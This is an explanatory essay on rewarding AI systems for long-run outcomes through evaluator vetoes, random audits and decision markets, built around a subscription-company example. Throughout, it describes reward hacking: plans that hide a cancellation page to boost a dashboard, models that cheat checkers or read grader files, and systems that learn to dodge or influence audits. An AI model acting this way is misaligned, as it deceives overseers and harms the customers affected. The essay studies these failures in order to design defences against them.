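The company could instead let evaluators reject plans they consider harmful and rank the rest by the three-month measurement. They reject plan C, which they had rated at −5. Of the remaining plans, B measures +2 and A measures +1, so the company chooses B. Any rejection threshold between −5 and +1 gives the same result.

The veto works because it uses each source for what it gets right. The evaluators were too enthusiastic about the redesign and too cautious about the reminders, but they recognized the purpose of the hidden page. The dashboard didn't reveal that purpose, but it ranked the two honest plans correctly. A veto also spares customers three months of plan C, which the company would have to run to calculate a weighted average. Online platforms already do something similar. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that launch decisions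 often depend on costs and benefits that the measurements don't capture, and that decision-makers should adjust an estimate when they know how a new experiment differs from past ones.

A veto fails if evaluators don't recognize the harm. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 plans, 100 of which exploit the dashboard, and evaluators have a 99 per cent chance of catching each of those 100. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that they miss at least one. That plan will probably have the highest measured result, so training will produce more plans like it, which are the ones evaluators find hardest to recognize. A plan that evaluators find doubtful but don't veto also keeps its full reward, whereas a weighted average would reduce that reward because their prediction was low.

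A plan can also spread harm over several steps. If evaluators consider the spring and autumn changes separately, each may look harmless enough to approve. Either evaluators need to see the changes together, or training has to keep the autumn figures from reinforcing the spring change.

Evaluators can veto too much as well. If they had worried slightly more that reminders would prompt cancellations and rejected plan B, the company would have been left with the redesign. A strict veto brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton object to, because strategies that experts misjudge are never tried. The early measurement also still has to rank the permitted plans correctly. If the company had checked after one month, while subscribers were enjoying the novelty, the redesign might have ranked first even without plan C.

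The reward for a rejected plan also has to be lower than the reward for any permitted plan. If developers set it at zero, a system whose honest plans usually score below zero will learn to propose plans that get rejected. But a lower reward gives the system a strong reason to avoid rejection, which it can do by writing better plans or by describing bad ones more attractively.

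## Randomly auditing a few episodes for long-run outcomes

Whether it uses a prediction, an early measurement or a veto, the subscription company still has to guess how a plan will turn out after a year. An audit, a careful investigation of what one episode led to, costs too much to run on every episode. The company can instead reward every episode immediately by prediction, audit a small random sample a year later, and use the findings to correct the rewards. The sample can represent the rest because chance alone decides which episodes it includes.

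### Learning from occasional rewards

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a similar problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Developers show the system its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but judge its performance on all of them. Learning from that fraction alone would be very slow, so the system also has to learn which readily available signals predict the real reward, and when they stop predicting it.

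"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose real reward comes from a detailed human inspection. The robot might learn that asking someone "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for the inspection, and later that looking for visible dirt is even easier. Hiding a mess under the rug would satisfy the person but fail the inspection, so occasional inspections give the robot a reason not to do it.

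*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this setup as one in which a system can practise in many settings but developers can measure its reward in only some of them. It assumes that both groups of settings come from the same distribution. Randomly choosing which episodes to audit satisfies this assumption, but choosing the plans that are easiest to investigate would not.

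Whether occasional corrections are enough depends on how much damage a system can do before they take effect. In 2021, Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Let D be the most that one decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions made before developers can train on the result of an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to do almost as well as a system that wants what its developers want, with a total shortfall of at most the order of

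D × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. But if an AI system proposes 1,000 plans a month and audits take a year, k is 12,000.

Christiano argued that in such a setting developers could train on a noisy reward, provided it was unbiased, meaning right on average. The mathematical guarantee behind this covers models simpler than neural networks, though he expected something similar to hold for neural networks. Developers can get an unbiased reward from a small number of long-run results by auditing episodes at random.

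### Correcting a prediction by lottery

Let f be the evaluator's prediction for an episode and p the probability of an audit. If there is no audit, the reward is f. If there is one and it finds outcome y, the reward is

f + (y − f)/p

Averaged over the lottery, this gives

(1 − p)f + p[f + (y − f)/p] = f + (y − f) = y

The prediction cancels out, so the reward is unbiased no matter how wrong the evaluator is. The error shows up as noise instead. The correction equals (y − f)/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

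variance = (y − f)²/p − (y − f)² = (y − f)²(1/p − 1)

The table applies a 5 per cent audit rate to the three subscription plans. In the last two columns, the audit uses only the company's twelve-month dashboard.

| Plan | Not audited | Audit finds true outcome | Average | Audit reads dashboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: redesign | 4 | −96 | −1 | −96 | −1 |
| B: billing reminders | 1 | 41 | 3 | 41 | 3 |
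| C: obscured cancellation page | −5 | −65 | −8 | 215 | 6 |

Plan B ranks first when audits find the true outcome, which neither outcome rewards nor foresight rewards achieved on their own. If auditors only copy the dashboard, plan C ranks first again, and the formula has turned a foresight reward into an outcome reward. Auditors therefore have to find the people who tried to cancel and work out what they lost.

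Auditors don't have to discover the harm every time. If they discover it in a share d of plan C's audits and believe the dashboard in the rest, the plan's average reward is 6 − 14d, which is below plan B's 3 once d exceeds 21 per cent. However, training will favour versions of plan C whose harm is harder to discover.

Dividing by p is necessary because if the company just replaced the prediction with the outcome in audited episodes, the redesign would average 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−1) = 3.75 and still rank first.

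Random auditing makes the rewards noisy. At a 5 per cent audit rate, the variance of the reward is 475 for plan A and 76 for plan B. It takes about 138 episodes of each plan for the gap between their average rewards to be twice its standard error, and about 270 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the standard used earlier. Those 138 episodes of each plan involve only about 14 audits in total. If the company only wanted to compare these two plans, it could audit each of them once instead of choosing episodes at random. That doesn't work in training, because almost every episode may contain a new plan that needs its own reward.

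### Choosing what to audit

Statisticians already use this formula to estimate averages when they can't check every case. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the probability of a check vary from case to case, in proportion to how wrong they expect the prediction to be. In their experiments, this method needed over 80 per cent fewer checks than classical methods.

The saving would be smaller in the subscription example. If the company knew that evaluators err by 5 points on redesigns and by 2 on reminders, it could audit 7.1 per cent of redesigns and 2.9 per cent of reminders. It would then need about 115 episodes of each instead of 138.

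Under this approach, an AI system could learn during training to avoid audits by writing plans that evaluators feel sure about. The formula stays unbiased as long as every plan has some chance of an audit, but the rewards can become extremely noisy when that chance is small. If confident evaluators audited only one redesign in 1,000, the audited one would get a reward of −4,996. The company should therefore set a minimum audit rate for every kind of plan.

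Better predictions reduce the noise without more audits, but a bad prediction can be worse than none. If evaluators had given the redesign a neutral 0 instead of 4, the variance of its reward would have been 19 instead of 475. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) analyses a similar combination of predictions and observed rewards, and shows how errors in the predictions and in the assumed probabilities affect the result. A company that runs its own lottery knows the probabilities exactly.

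### Reward, training data or measurement

A company can use an audit's finding to correct the reward, as above, or to train the evaluator. It can also keep the finding out of training and use it only to measure how well the AI system is doing.

Training the evaluator on audit results lets each audit improve many later predictions. If the evaluator learns why one redesign disappointed subscribers, it can lower its predictions for similar redesigns. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) applies this idea to robots. One model predicts how well a robot's planned actions will work from an imagined video of them. A second model, the auditor, learns from cases where the prediction was high but the real result was poor, so it can flag similar overestimates. The first model stays fixed during this training.

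The same audit shouldn't be used both to correct a reward and to train the evaluator that produces it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that this kind of estimate is unbiased only if the prediction is independent of the probabilities used to weight the correction. Suppose the evaluator memorizes the outcome of −1 for every audited redesign but still predicts 4 for the others. The correction then disappears, and the average is 3.75 again. The company can avoid this by calculating the correction with the prediction the evaluator made before the lottery.

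Audits reserved for measurement can show how far to trust an evaluator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies this for language models that grade other models' work. In an invented example, an AI evaluator approves 80 per cent of 10,000 plans. Investigators audit 200 at random and find that it wrongly approved 26 and wrongly rejected 2, so its approval rate is 12 percentage points too high. The corrected success rate is 68 per cent, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from auditing only 200 plans, so having the AI evaluator grade another million would hardly reduce it.

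Developers can also look for faults in the training process. For *Avalon-M1* (2026), its developers searched 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions every one to three days for warning signs such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also reconstructed the work in the three highest-scoring sessions for each of their 147 training environments, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The highest-scoring sessions are a sensible place to look for reward hacking, but such a sample can't show how common it is overall.

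If the company starts using its measurement audits as rewards, it loses its independent check. Suppose investigators always overlook customers who gave up trying to cancel by telephone. Audits kept out of training would underestimate this harm but would not make it more common. If audits determine the reward, plans that harm customers in this way score better than plans whose harm investigators can see, so training makes such plans more common. Audit results then improve even though customers are still being harmed. A new random sample would not reveal the problem, because the same investigators would overlook the same harm.

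The company could have a second team investigate some episodes using different methods and keep its findings from the people who run training. The check still weakens if managers repeatedly use these findings to choose between versions of the system, because they will favour versions that happen to exploit the second team's blind spots.

### Tests on language models

In 2026, researchers tried partial audits on tasks where a stronger automatic check can find the true outcome within minutes. These experiments test how training responds to occasional corrections, but not whether anyone can establish the outcome of a year-long plan.

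Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some outside information is necessary to tell whether a checker accepts wrong answers. If the checker accepts the same answers in two worlds, but all of them are correct in one world and some are wrong in the other, the training records are identical, so no analysis of them can tell the two worlds apart.

The researchers then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers and steered training away from the wrong ones, 95.2 per cent of the model's answers were correct, close to the 97.2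 per cent achieved by auditing every accepted answer.

Their method steers training directly instead of changing the reward, and it may be fragile. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the original version on a model six times as large. The model's behaviour collapsed within one training step, and they had to adapt the method.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems by treating each model's most frequent answer as correct. Performance rose at first, then collapsed as training reinforced the models' mistakes. Replacing a random selection of these answers with true ones, given no extra weight, did not prevent the collapse, probably because the errors in the remaining answers still counted in full, which is also why the redesign averaged 3.75. Their method uses true answers for 20 per cent of the problems,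 chosen for how much a correction is likely to change training. It also uses those true answers to train classifiers that judge which other answers are reliable, and discards problems whose answers seem unreliable but aren't worth checking.

Li and colleagues tested the audit formula more directly. In their Countdown task, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could cheat by changing the target. The basic check gave 1.2 points for a pass and 0.2 for a failure, and the researchers audited 28 per cent of passes. If a caught cheat counts as an ordinary failure, the formula gives it a reward of 1.2 + (0.2 − 1.2)/0.28 = −2.37. In a single run with this reward, cheats fell from about a quarter of attempts at the start to 15 per cent by the end.

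Setting the target average reward at −0.8, which is worse than the reward for failure, reduced cheating to below 1 per cent in all three runs. But these models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with a fixed penalty and audits directed at the groups of attempts with the fewest passes. Models trained with every pass audited scored within about two points of those trained with directed audits, which suggests that most of the loss came from randomness rather than from the target reward.

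### Deterrence

Random audits may seem to work like ticket inspections on a train, where a heavy fine makes up for a small chance of getting caught. If fooling the evaluator raises the reward by G and an audit exposes it with probability p, a fine F makes cheating unprofitable on average when

F > G/p

With a 5 per cent audit rate, the fine must be more than 20 times the gain to deter cheating. If investigators recognize only half the cheating they examine, the fine must be more than 40 times the gain. The audit formula sets the fine at the break-even point. Evaluators overrate the redesign by 5 points, and an audit takes away 100 points, so auditing 5 per cent of episodes removes 5 points on average.

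In Li and colleagues' programming task, random audits did little to reduce cheating because the penalty was too small. A program got 3.5 points if it passed the basic check and 0.5 if it ran but failed. The model could cheat by supplying its own tests. With a random third of passes audited and a reward of −2.5 for each cheat caught, cheating still averaged about 1.5 points, three times as much as an honest failure. By the end of training, 36 to 56 per cent of attempts were cheats, depending on the run and on how the researchers drew the sample, which was close to the 53 per cent without audits.

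The same penalty almost eliminated cheating when the researchers audited the groups with the fewest passes first. The training method compares each program with other attempts at the same problem, so a cheating program gets the strongest reinforcement when most of the others fail. Auditing a third or a fifth of passes this way worked, but auditing a tenth did not. At a tenth, raising the penalty to −11.5 suppressed cheating for a while, but it returned.

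Even a large enough penalty may not affect training as expected. In another comparison, each pass had a 40 per cent chance of an audit and a caught cheat received a reward of −11.5, so the average reward for cheating was about −2.5. Auditing whole groups at this rate still failed to suppress cheating in both runs. Training rescaled the rewards within each group, which limited the effect of a large penalty.

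Capping extreme rewards, another way to keep training stable, causes a similar problem. If the subscription company limited every reward to between −10 and 10, the redesign would average 3.3 and the reminders 1.45, so training would favor the redesign.

The threat of a fine can persuade a passenger to buy a ticket even if they have never been fined, but training changes a system through the rewards it actually gives. At a 5 per cent audit rate, there is a 51 per cent chance that the first 13 cheats all escape audit, and training then reinforces each of them. If audits take a year to produce findings, training reinforces every successful cheat for a year before the first penalty. A capable model that knows about the audits might be deterred as a passenger would be, but it could also work out how to pass them. Penalizing it for what investigators discover may then teach it to plan beyond the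 investigation, as Christiano feared.

The system might also try to influence which episodes get audited. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies tasks where a reward is visible only under certain conditions, such as after the system presses a button, and the system may be able to predict or control when the reward is visible. The company should therefore wait until an episode has ended to decide at random whether to audit it, using a computer that the system can't access.

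### What a clean set of audits can show

Suppose the company audits 300 random episodes and finds no serious failures. If 1 per cent of all episodes had serious failures, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The company can therefore be roughly 95 per cent confident that the serious failure rate is below 1 per cent. For n audits with no serious failures, the upper limit on the rate at the same confidence is about 3/n.

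At 1,000 plans a month, a rate just below this limit would still mean almost ten failures a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean audits, or 50 years at 50 audits a month. The calculation also assumes that investigators recognize every failure. If they miss half, 300 clean audits can only show that the rate is below about 2 per cent.

Random audits are therefore much better at measuring common faults than at ruling out rare ones. To find rare faults, the company would do better to investigate suspicious episodes too, and to keep them separate from the random sample.

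### When the findings come too late

An audit can't undo harm. If the company hides its cancellation page in January and learns the outcome the following January, the correction makes such plans less common, but customers have already paid for a year. That delay is tolerable only in a low-stakes setting, where no plan can do much damage before its audit is finished. Christiano's definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. A plan that might do either needs to be vetoed before anyone carries it out.

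The policy will also have changed by the time the findings arrive, and the new one may never propose the audited plan. Developers can partly adjust for this by weighting each finding by how much more or less likely the new policy is to act the same way. These weights become unstable over long episodes. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely to make each of 50 decisions, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Weighting also can't estimate the outcomes of plans that the old policy never made.

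For year-long plans, audits are therefore probably more useful for training evaluators than for correcting individual rewards. Evaluators who learn that subscribers tire of redesigns can use this to judge a redesign nobody has tried. They may still fail to foresee the effects of a new kind of plan, so some audits should always cover recent episodes.

Finally, investigators also face the credit assignment problem and may be unable to separate a plan's effect from everything else that happened that year. The audit formula magnifies their uncertainty, so if their estimate of each outcome has a standard deviation of 3 customers per 100, the variance of every plan's reward rises by 3²/0.05 = 180. Telling plan A from plan B then takes about 228 episodes of each instead of 138. Investigators could make a fair comparison if the company kept the plan out of some randomly chosen regions, but the company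 would have to arrange this before the plan begins, for every episode it might later audit.

Even such comparisons can't capture some outcomes. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task "hopeless" if nobody ever observes its rewards. Christiano warned that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Each change could pass its own audit, because the harm appears only when someone looks at the changes together.

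## Decision markets and conditional forecasts

The subscription company could also pay other people to improve its predictions. In a decision market, forecasters bet on the result of each plan the company might adopt. The company then uses the prices to choose a plan, or to reward the AI system that wrote the plans. Anyone who knows that subscribers soon tire of redesigns can profit by betting against one, so the company doesn't have to know in advance whose judgement to trust.

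### Bets that depend on a decision

In *Policy Markets* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson asked how voters could find out whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more likely. He imagined one contract that pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and another that pays $1 if Clinton wins and there is no war. If the first costs 6 cents and the two together cost 60 cents, traders put the chance of war under Clinton at 6/60, or 10 per cent. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if he loses. Hanson also described a simpler version, in which the organizer calls off the bets and returns the money if the condition isn't met.

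Hanson later proposed governing countries this way and called the idea futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and market prices would show which policies speculators expected to raise it. In an early real example, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet on each party's vote share in the 1996 American election depending on whom the Republicans nominated. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, used these prices to show how a party could compare possible candidates.

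For the subscription company, a contract on each plan could pay $10, plus $1 for every extra customer per 100 that the plan keeps after twelve months, or minus $1 for every one it loses. If the company doesn't adopt the plan, buyers get a refund. Traders who agreed with the company's evaluators would pay $14 for the redesign, $11 for the billing reminders and $5 for the obscured cancellation page. The company can subtract $10 from each price and give the AI system the result as its reward on the day the market closes, even though the traders wait a year to be paid.

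### Proper scoring rules

A company that pays for forecasts has to make honesty profitable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a plan has a 70 per cent chance of success. If the company deducts the distance between the forecast and the result from the payment, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, an honest forecast costs the forecaster 0.42 on average. Claiming to be certain of success costs only 0.30, so the forecaster should exaggerate. If the company instead deducts the square of the distance, as the Brier score does, an honest forecast costs 0.21 on average, which is less than the 0.30 for claiming certainty.

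A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

To combine several people's knowledge, Hanson suggested letting forecasters revise a shared forecast in turn and paying each of them for the improvement:

payment = score of the new forecast − score of the previous forecast

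Someone who repeats the existing forecast gets nothing, and someone who makes it worse has to pay. The intermediate scores cancel out when added up, so the company's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part.

### When the highest forecast always wins

If the company always adopts the plan with the highest forecast, it never sees what the other plans would have done, so it can't score forecasts about them. Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* with a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60 per cent for developer A and 80 per cent for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent.

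An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A. The expert earns more by pushing B's forecast below 70 per cent. The manager then hires A, pays the expert for improving A's forecast, and never discovers that B's forecast was false.

In the subscription example, a forecaster can profit from getting a bad plan adopted. The evaluators predict +4 for the redesign and +1 for the reminders. One forecaster knows that the redesign will lose 1 customer per 100 but has nothing to add about the other plans. If the company scores forecasts by their squared error, correcting +4 to −1 earns the forecaster 25 points, but only if the company adopts the redesign. An honest correction would lead the company to choose the reminders instead, so the forecaster would earn nothing.

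The forecaster could instead lower the redesign's forecast only to +1.1, which keeps the redesign in first place and earns the forecaster about 21 points. Or they could correct the forecast fully and claim that the reminders will lose 1.5 customers, in which case the company adopts the redesign and the forecaster earns the full 25 points.

### Choosing at random and dividing by the probability

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every plan some chance of adoption and to divide each payment by that chance:

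payment = improvement in the adopted plan's score / probability of adopting it

Suppose the company gives the plan with the highest final forecast a probability of 0.9, and the other two 0.05 each. Let s be the improvement a forecaster has made to each plan's score. If the reminders are in first place, the expected payment is

0.9 × s(B)/0.9 + 0.05 × s(A)/0.05 + 0.05 × s(C)/0.05 = s(A) + s(B) + s(C)

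Because the probabilities cancel, forecasters expect to earn as much as they would if the company carried out all three plans and scored every forecast, so they gain nothing by changing which plan comes first.

| What the forecaster reports | Plan in first place | Expected payment, highest always wins | Expected payment, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: A −1, B +1 | B | 0 | 25 |
| A +1.1, B +1 | A | 20.6 | 20.6 |
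| A −1, B −1.5 | A | 25 | 18.75 |

The false claim about the reminders now reduces the forecaster's reward by 6.25 points on average, because the company might adopt them and see their actual effect. As with random audits, dividing by a small probability makes rewards noisy. The honest forecaster has a 1 in 20 chance of getting 500 points, if the company adopts the redesign, and otherwise gets nothing.

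The company also pays for honesty by sometimes carrying out poor plans. With true outcomes of +3 for the reminders, −1 for the redesign and −8 for the obscured page, its average result is

0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−8) = 2.25

Always choosing the reminders would give 3. Most of the loss comes from the obscured page, so evaluators should veto plans like it before the market opens. With only the other two plans in the market, chosen with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 2.8.

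Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every plan has some chance of adoption. Suppose a plan has no chance of adoption, and two forecasters disagree only about that plan. The company will never observe an outcome that shows whose forecast was better, so no payment rule can give both of them a strict incentive to tell the truth.

Giving a poor plan a lower probability means it is chosen less often, but raises the largest possible payment. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the forecaster would earn 25,000 points for the 25-point correction. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a budget and then giving the favourite plan the highest probability the budget allows.

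Their result assumes that forecasters care about average earnings rather than risk, and that each forecaster thinks only about the current forecast. A forecaster who plans to trade again later may still mislead others first. The result also does not cover forecasters with an outside interest in the decision, such as a developer who wants the job.

*Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) also showed that a decision-maker can avoid random choice by asking a single expert to recommend an action. One way is to give the expert a share of the profit. If the expert is an AI system, however, a share of the measured profit is an outcome reward, which brings back the incentive to manipulate the measurement.

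### Trading contracts instead of reporting numbers

Traders are used to buying and selling, so Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version of the random-choice market with tradable contracts. If the company adopts a plan and it succeeds, a contract on its success pays $1 divided by the probability of adopting that plan, which is $1.11 for a probability of 0.9 and $20 for 0.05. If the company adopts another plan, the contract pays nothing and the buyer gets no refund. The larger payout makes up for this, so traders expect to earn the same as they would from scores.

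The two versions distribute risk very differently. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a forecaster raises the estimated chance of a good result from 50 to 88 per cent for one action and lowers it from 50 to 27 per cent for another. If the first action has a 5 per cent chance of adoption, their formulas give the following worst cases.

| Version | Forecaster's largest loss | Organizer's largest loss |
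|---|---|---|
| Scores | $28.70 | $11.30 |
| Contracts | $2.10 | $37.90 |

Traders can't lose more than they paid for their contracts, but the organizer can't cap its own loss in advance, because it doesn't know how many contracts people will buy. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of this risk.

### Forecasting a private signal

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, found a way to pay forecasters without choosing plans at random. The decision-maker has private evidence about one of the plans, such as a small customer survey. Forecasters predict this evidence instead of the plan's outcome. She scores them against it immediately, combines their final forecast with her evidence, and chooses the plan that looks best. Her choice doesn't affect anyone's payment, so forecasters have no reason to distort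 it.

A decision-maker with no evidence of her own could get some from an adviser who receives a share of the profit. She could also ask two people with separate evidence and check their reports against each other. Both approaches fail if the adviser or the two people collude with the forecasters.

In a simulation with three forecasters, each piece of evidence pointed the right way two-thirds of the time. After about 5 million training steps, the decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence and combined it correctly.

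This method removes both the year's wait for payment and the random choice, but its results then depend entirely on the secret evidence. If that evidence is a survey asking subscribers whether they like a mock-up, it will favour the redesign, and forecasters will earn money by predicting the subscribers' enthusiasm. Training an AI system on the resulting forecasts would favour plans that do well in surveys. Like any surrogate, the survey has to keep tracking the true outcome even after training has begun to exploit it.

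### Training forecasters on market scores

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), Wang and Pfeiffer tested whether learning systems respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. A decision-maker chose between two urns and wanted one of the "red" type, in which two-thirds of the balls were red, compared with one-third in the other type. Each simulated forecaster drew a ball in secret and then revised the shared forecast for both urns. The decision-maker took the urn with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other urn the rest of the time.

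The forecasters learned to report accurately. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 did as well as a single forecaster that saw every ball. Larger groups took no longer to become accurate, but the single forecaster took longer when it had more balls to consider. The decision-maker still did somewhat worse than an ideal one because it sometimes had to take the less promising urn.

When the decision-maker always chose the urn with the highest forecast, some forecasters working alone learned to manipulate the choice. After drawing a red ball from one urn, they gave the other an unfairly low forecast so that the decision-maker would choose the urn they knew about. Most learned to report honestly, although manipulation would have earned them more. In groups of three, the first forecaster learned to overrate both urns and took most of the reward, while the other two corrected its exaggerations. The final forecasts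 were still quite accurate.

Each of these forecasters had only twelve adjustable numbers, and training changed those numbers in small steps. Wang and Pfeiffer think this made some manipulative strategies hard to find. A language model that can read the market's rules might work out these strategies directly.

### What a decision reveals

Conditional prices can mislead even when traders are honest. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that these prices reflect what people would expect on learning of a decision, which can differ from what the decision would cause. For example, traders who think Tesla would do slightly better under a new chief executive may still bet on a lower share price if the board dismisses Elon Musk. His dismissal might suggest that the board's chair wants to hurt him and will damage the company to do it.

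Making the decision solely by market price doesn't necessarily help. In Dynomight's example, an organizer will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59 per cent probability, or always lands tails.

Now suppose traders expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B is the heads coin or the tails coin. If it is the heads coin, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and its buyers will win. If it is the tails coin, its price will collapse, the organizer will flip coin A, and coin B's buyers will get their money back. Traders will therefore pay more for coin B, even though they think coin A is more likely to land heads.

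*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, turned this into a real market. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. By the time the market closed, however, they knew what kind of coin coin B was, and the two prices were in the correct order.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices can be badly biased, including at the moment of decision. He analyses a version in which the organizer is equally likely to close the market first or to reveal the truth about coin B first. If the market closes first, the organizer flips coin B because it has the higher price. If the truth comes out first, the organizer flips coin B only if it is the heads coin. The chance of heads, given that the organizer flips coin B, is therefore

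0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

Traders will pay 74 cents for coin B, and whenever the market closes early, the organizer flips the worse coin.

Hanson replies that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. He would avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision just before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organizer can hold a new market at each possible time and include waiting as an option.

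FutureSearch, which produces forecasts for decision-makers, gives similar advice. It treats a conditional forecast as causal only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it would be hard to reverse. A company choosing among an AI system's plans could meet all four conditions.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that would be adopted based on their prices. This sacrifices less than adopting unpopular proposals at random, and it shows what happens when a proposed change is not made. But forecasters never get paid for what they know about a proposal whose price was too low for adoption, so the problem that Chen and colleagues identified remains.

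### The bronze bull

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias persists even if the decision depends only on prices. In its main example, somebody proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Every trader knows the bull is a waste of money, but traders also think that others would support it only if they had good news about the economy. They therefore expect good times if the bull is approved and bad times if it isn't, so contracts conditional on approval cost more than those conditional on rejection, and the government builds the bull. A useful rescue package can fail for the opposite reason, because its approval would suggest that a crisis is coming.

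The essay offers tentative evidence from Ford, which ran internal markets in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders were far too optimistic about features that traded at low and intermediate prices. They may have assumed that managers would test a feature only if they knew something good about it. But Ford also said it hadn't shown some of the features to customers and might have cancelled those bets, which could explain the pattern instead.

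The essay also gives reason to doubt that deciding a few cases at random would help. If traders approve the bull in 90 per cent of good times, deciding 5 per cent of cases by coin toss lowers that rate only to 88 per cent, so approval still suggests that times are good.

This criticism works against markets that pay the same amount however likely the decision was. Dividing payments by the probability removes the bias, as the coin market shows. Suppose the organizer flips the coin with the higher price 90 per cent of the time and the other coin 10 per cent of the time, and traders learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. Someone who paid x for coin B expects

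- 0.9 × (1 − x)/0.9 = 1 − x if it is the heads coin
- 0.1 × (0 − x)/0.1 = −x if it is the tails coin

With chances of 0.59 and 0.41, the average is 0.59 − x, so the contract is worth exactly 59 cents. The losses on the tails coin are now large enough to make up for their rarity. The same approach would remove the bias from the bronze bull's price, but the government would sometimes have to build the bull.

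Dynomight offers a proof that no payment formula can make traders bid what they believe. The proof assumes that the organizer cancels the bets whenever the price is too low, so it doesn't apply to a market in which every option has some chance of being chosen. Dynomight agrees that solutions exist but says each has a drawback.

### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose managers give a plan more staff and money when its forecast is high, so that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the forecast is above 50 per cent and 2 per cent of the time if the forecast is lower. Forecasts of 90 per cent and 2 per cent would then both be accurate. The expected Brier penalty for an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first and about 0.02 for the second. Training a forecaster to minimise this penalty would therefore favour predicting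 failure and causing it, because the plan's failure without the extra resources is more certain than its success with them.

Dividing a forecast's score by the probability of adoption doesn't correct for the forecast's effect on how well the plan works after the company has adopted it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, an AI system that earns a score only when nobody reads its answer.

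1. The system records its forecast where nobody can see it.
2. A random device decides, say with a probability of 5 per cent, that the forecast will stay sealed.
3. If it stays sealed, the company carries out the plan without reading it, and later scores the forecast against the result.
4. Otherwise, people read the forecast and use it, but the system gets no score.

Only forecasts that couldn't have influenced anybody are scored, so the system gains nothing by steering events. But this means its forecasts describe what will happen if nobody reads them. If managers would rescue a struggling plan after seeing a warning, the forecast won't show how well the rescue would work. The company also has to carry out some plans without a forecast to guide it, and only one forecast in 20 produces training data.

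Keeping a market's forecast sealed is harder because traders learn from one another's prices. The company would have to collect sealed forecasts from separate AI systems and keep every copy from the people running the plan.

### Paying an AI system by the price of its plans

AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, so a company could run a market of them and get prices in minutes. Using these prices as approval fits MONA's rules in form, since the company knows the price before the plan has any results.

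The difficulty is that traders price the contracts according to what they expect the company to measure. The table shows what well-informed traders would pay for the $10 contracts if the company settled them using either its dashboard or an audit of the true outcome.

| Plan | Price if traders agree with the evaluators | Price if the dashboard decides | Price if an audit decides |
|---|---|---|---|
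| A: redesign | $14 | $9 | $9 |
| B: billing reminders | $11 | $13 | $13 |
| C: obscured cancellation page | $5 | $16 | $2 |

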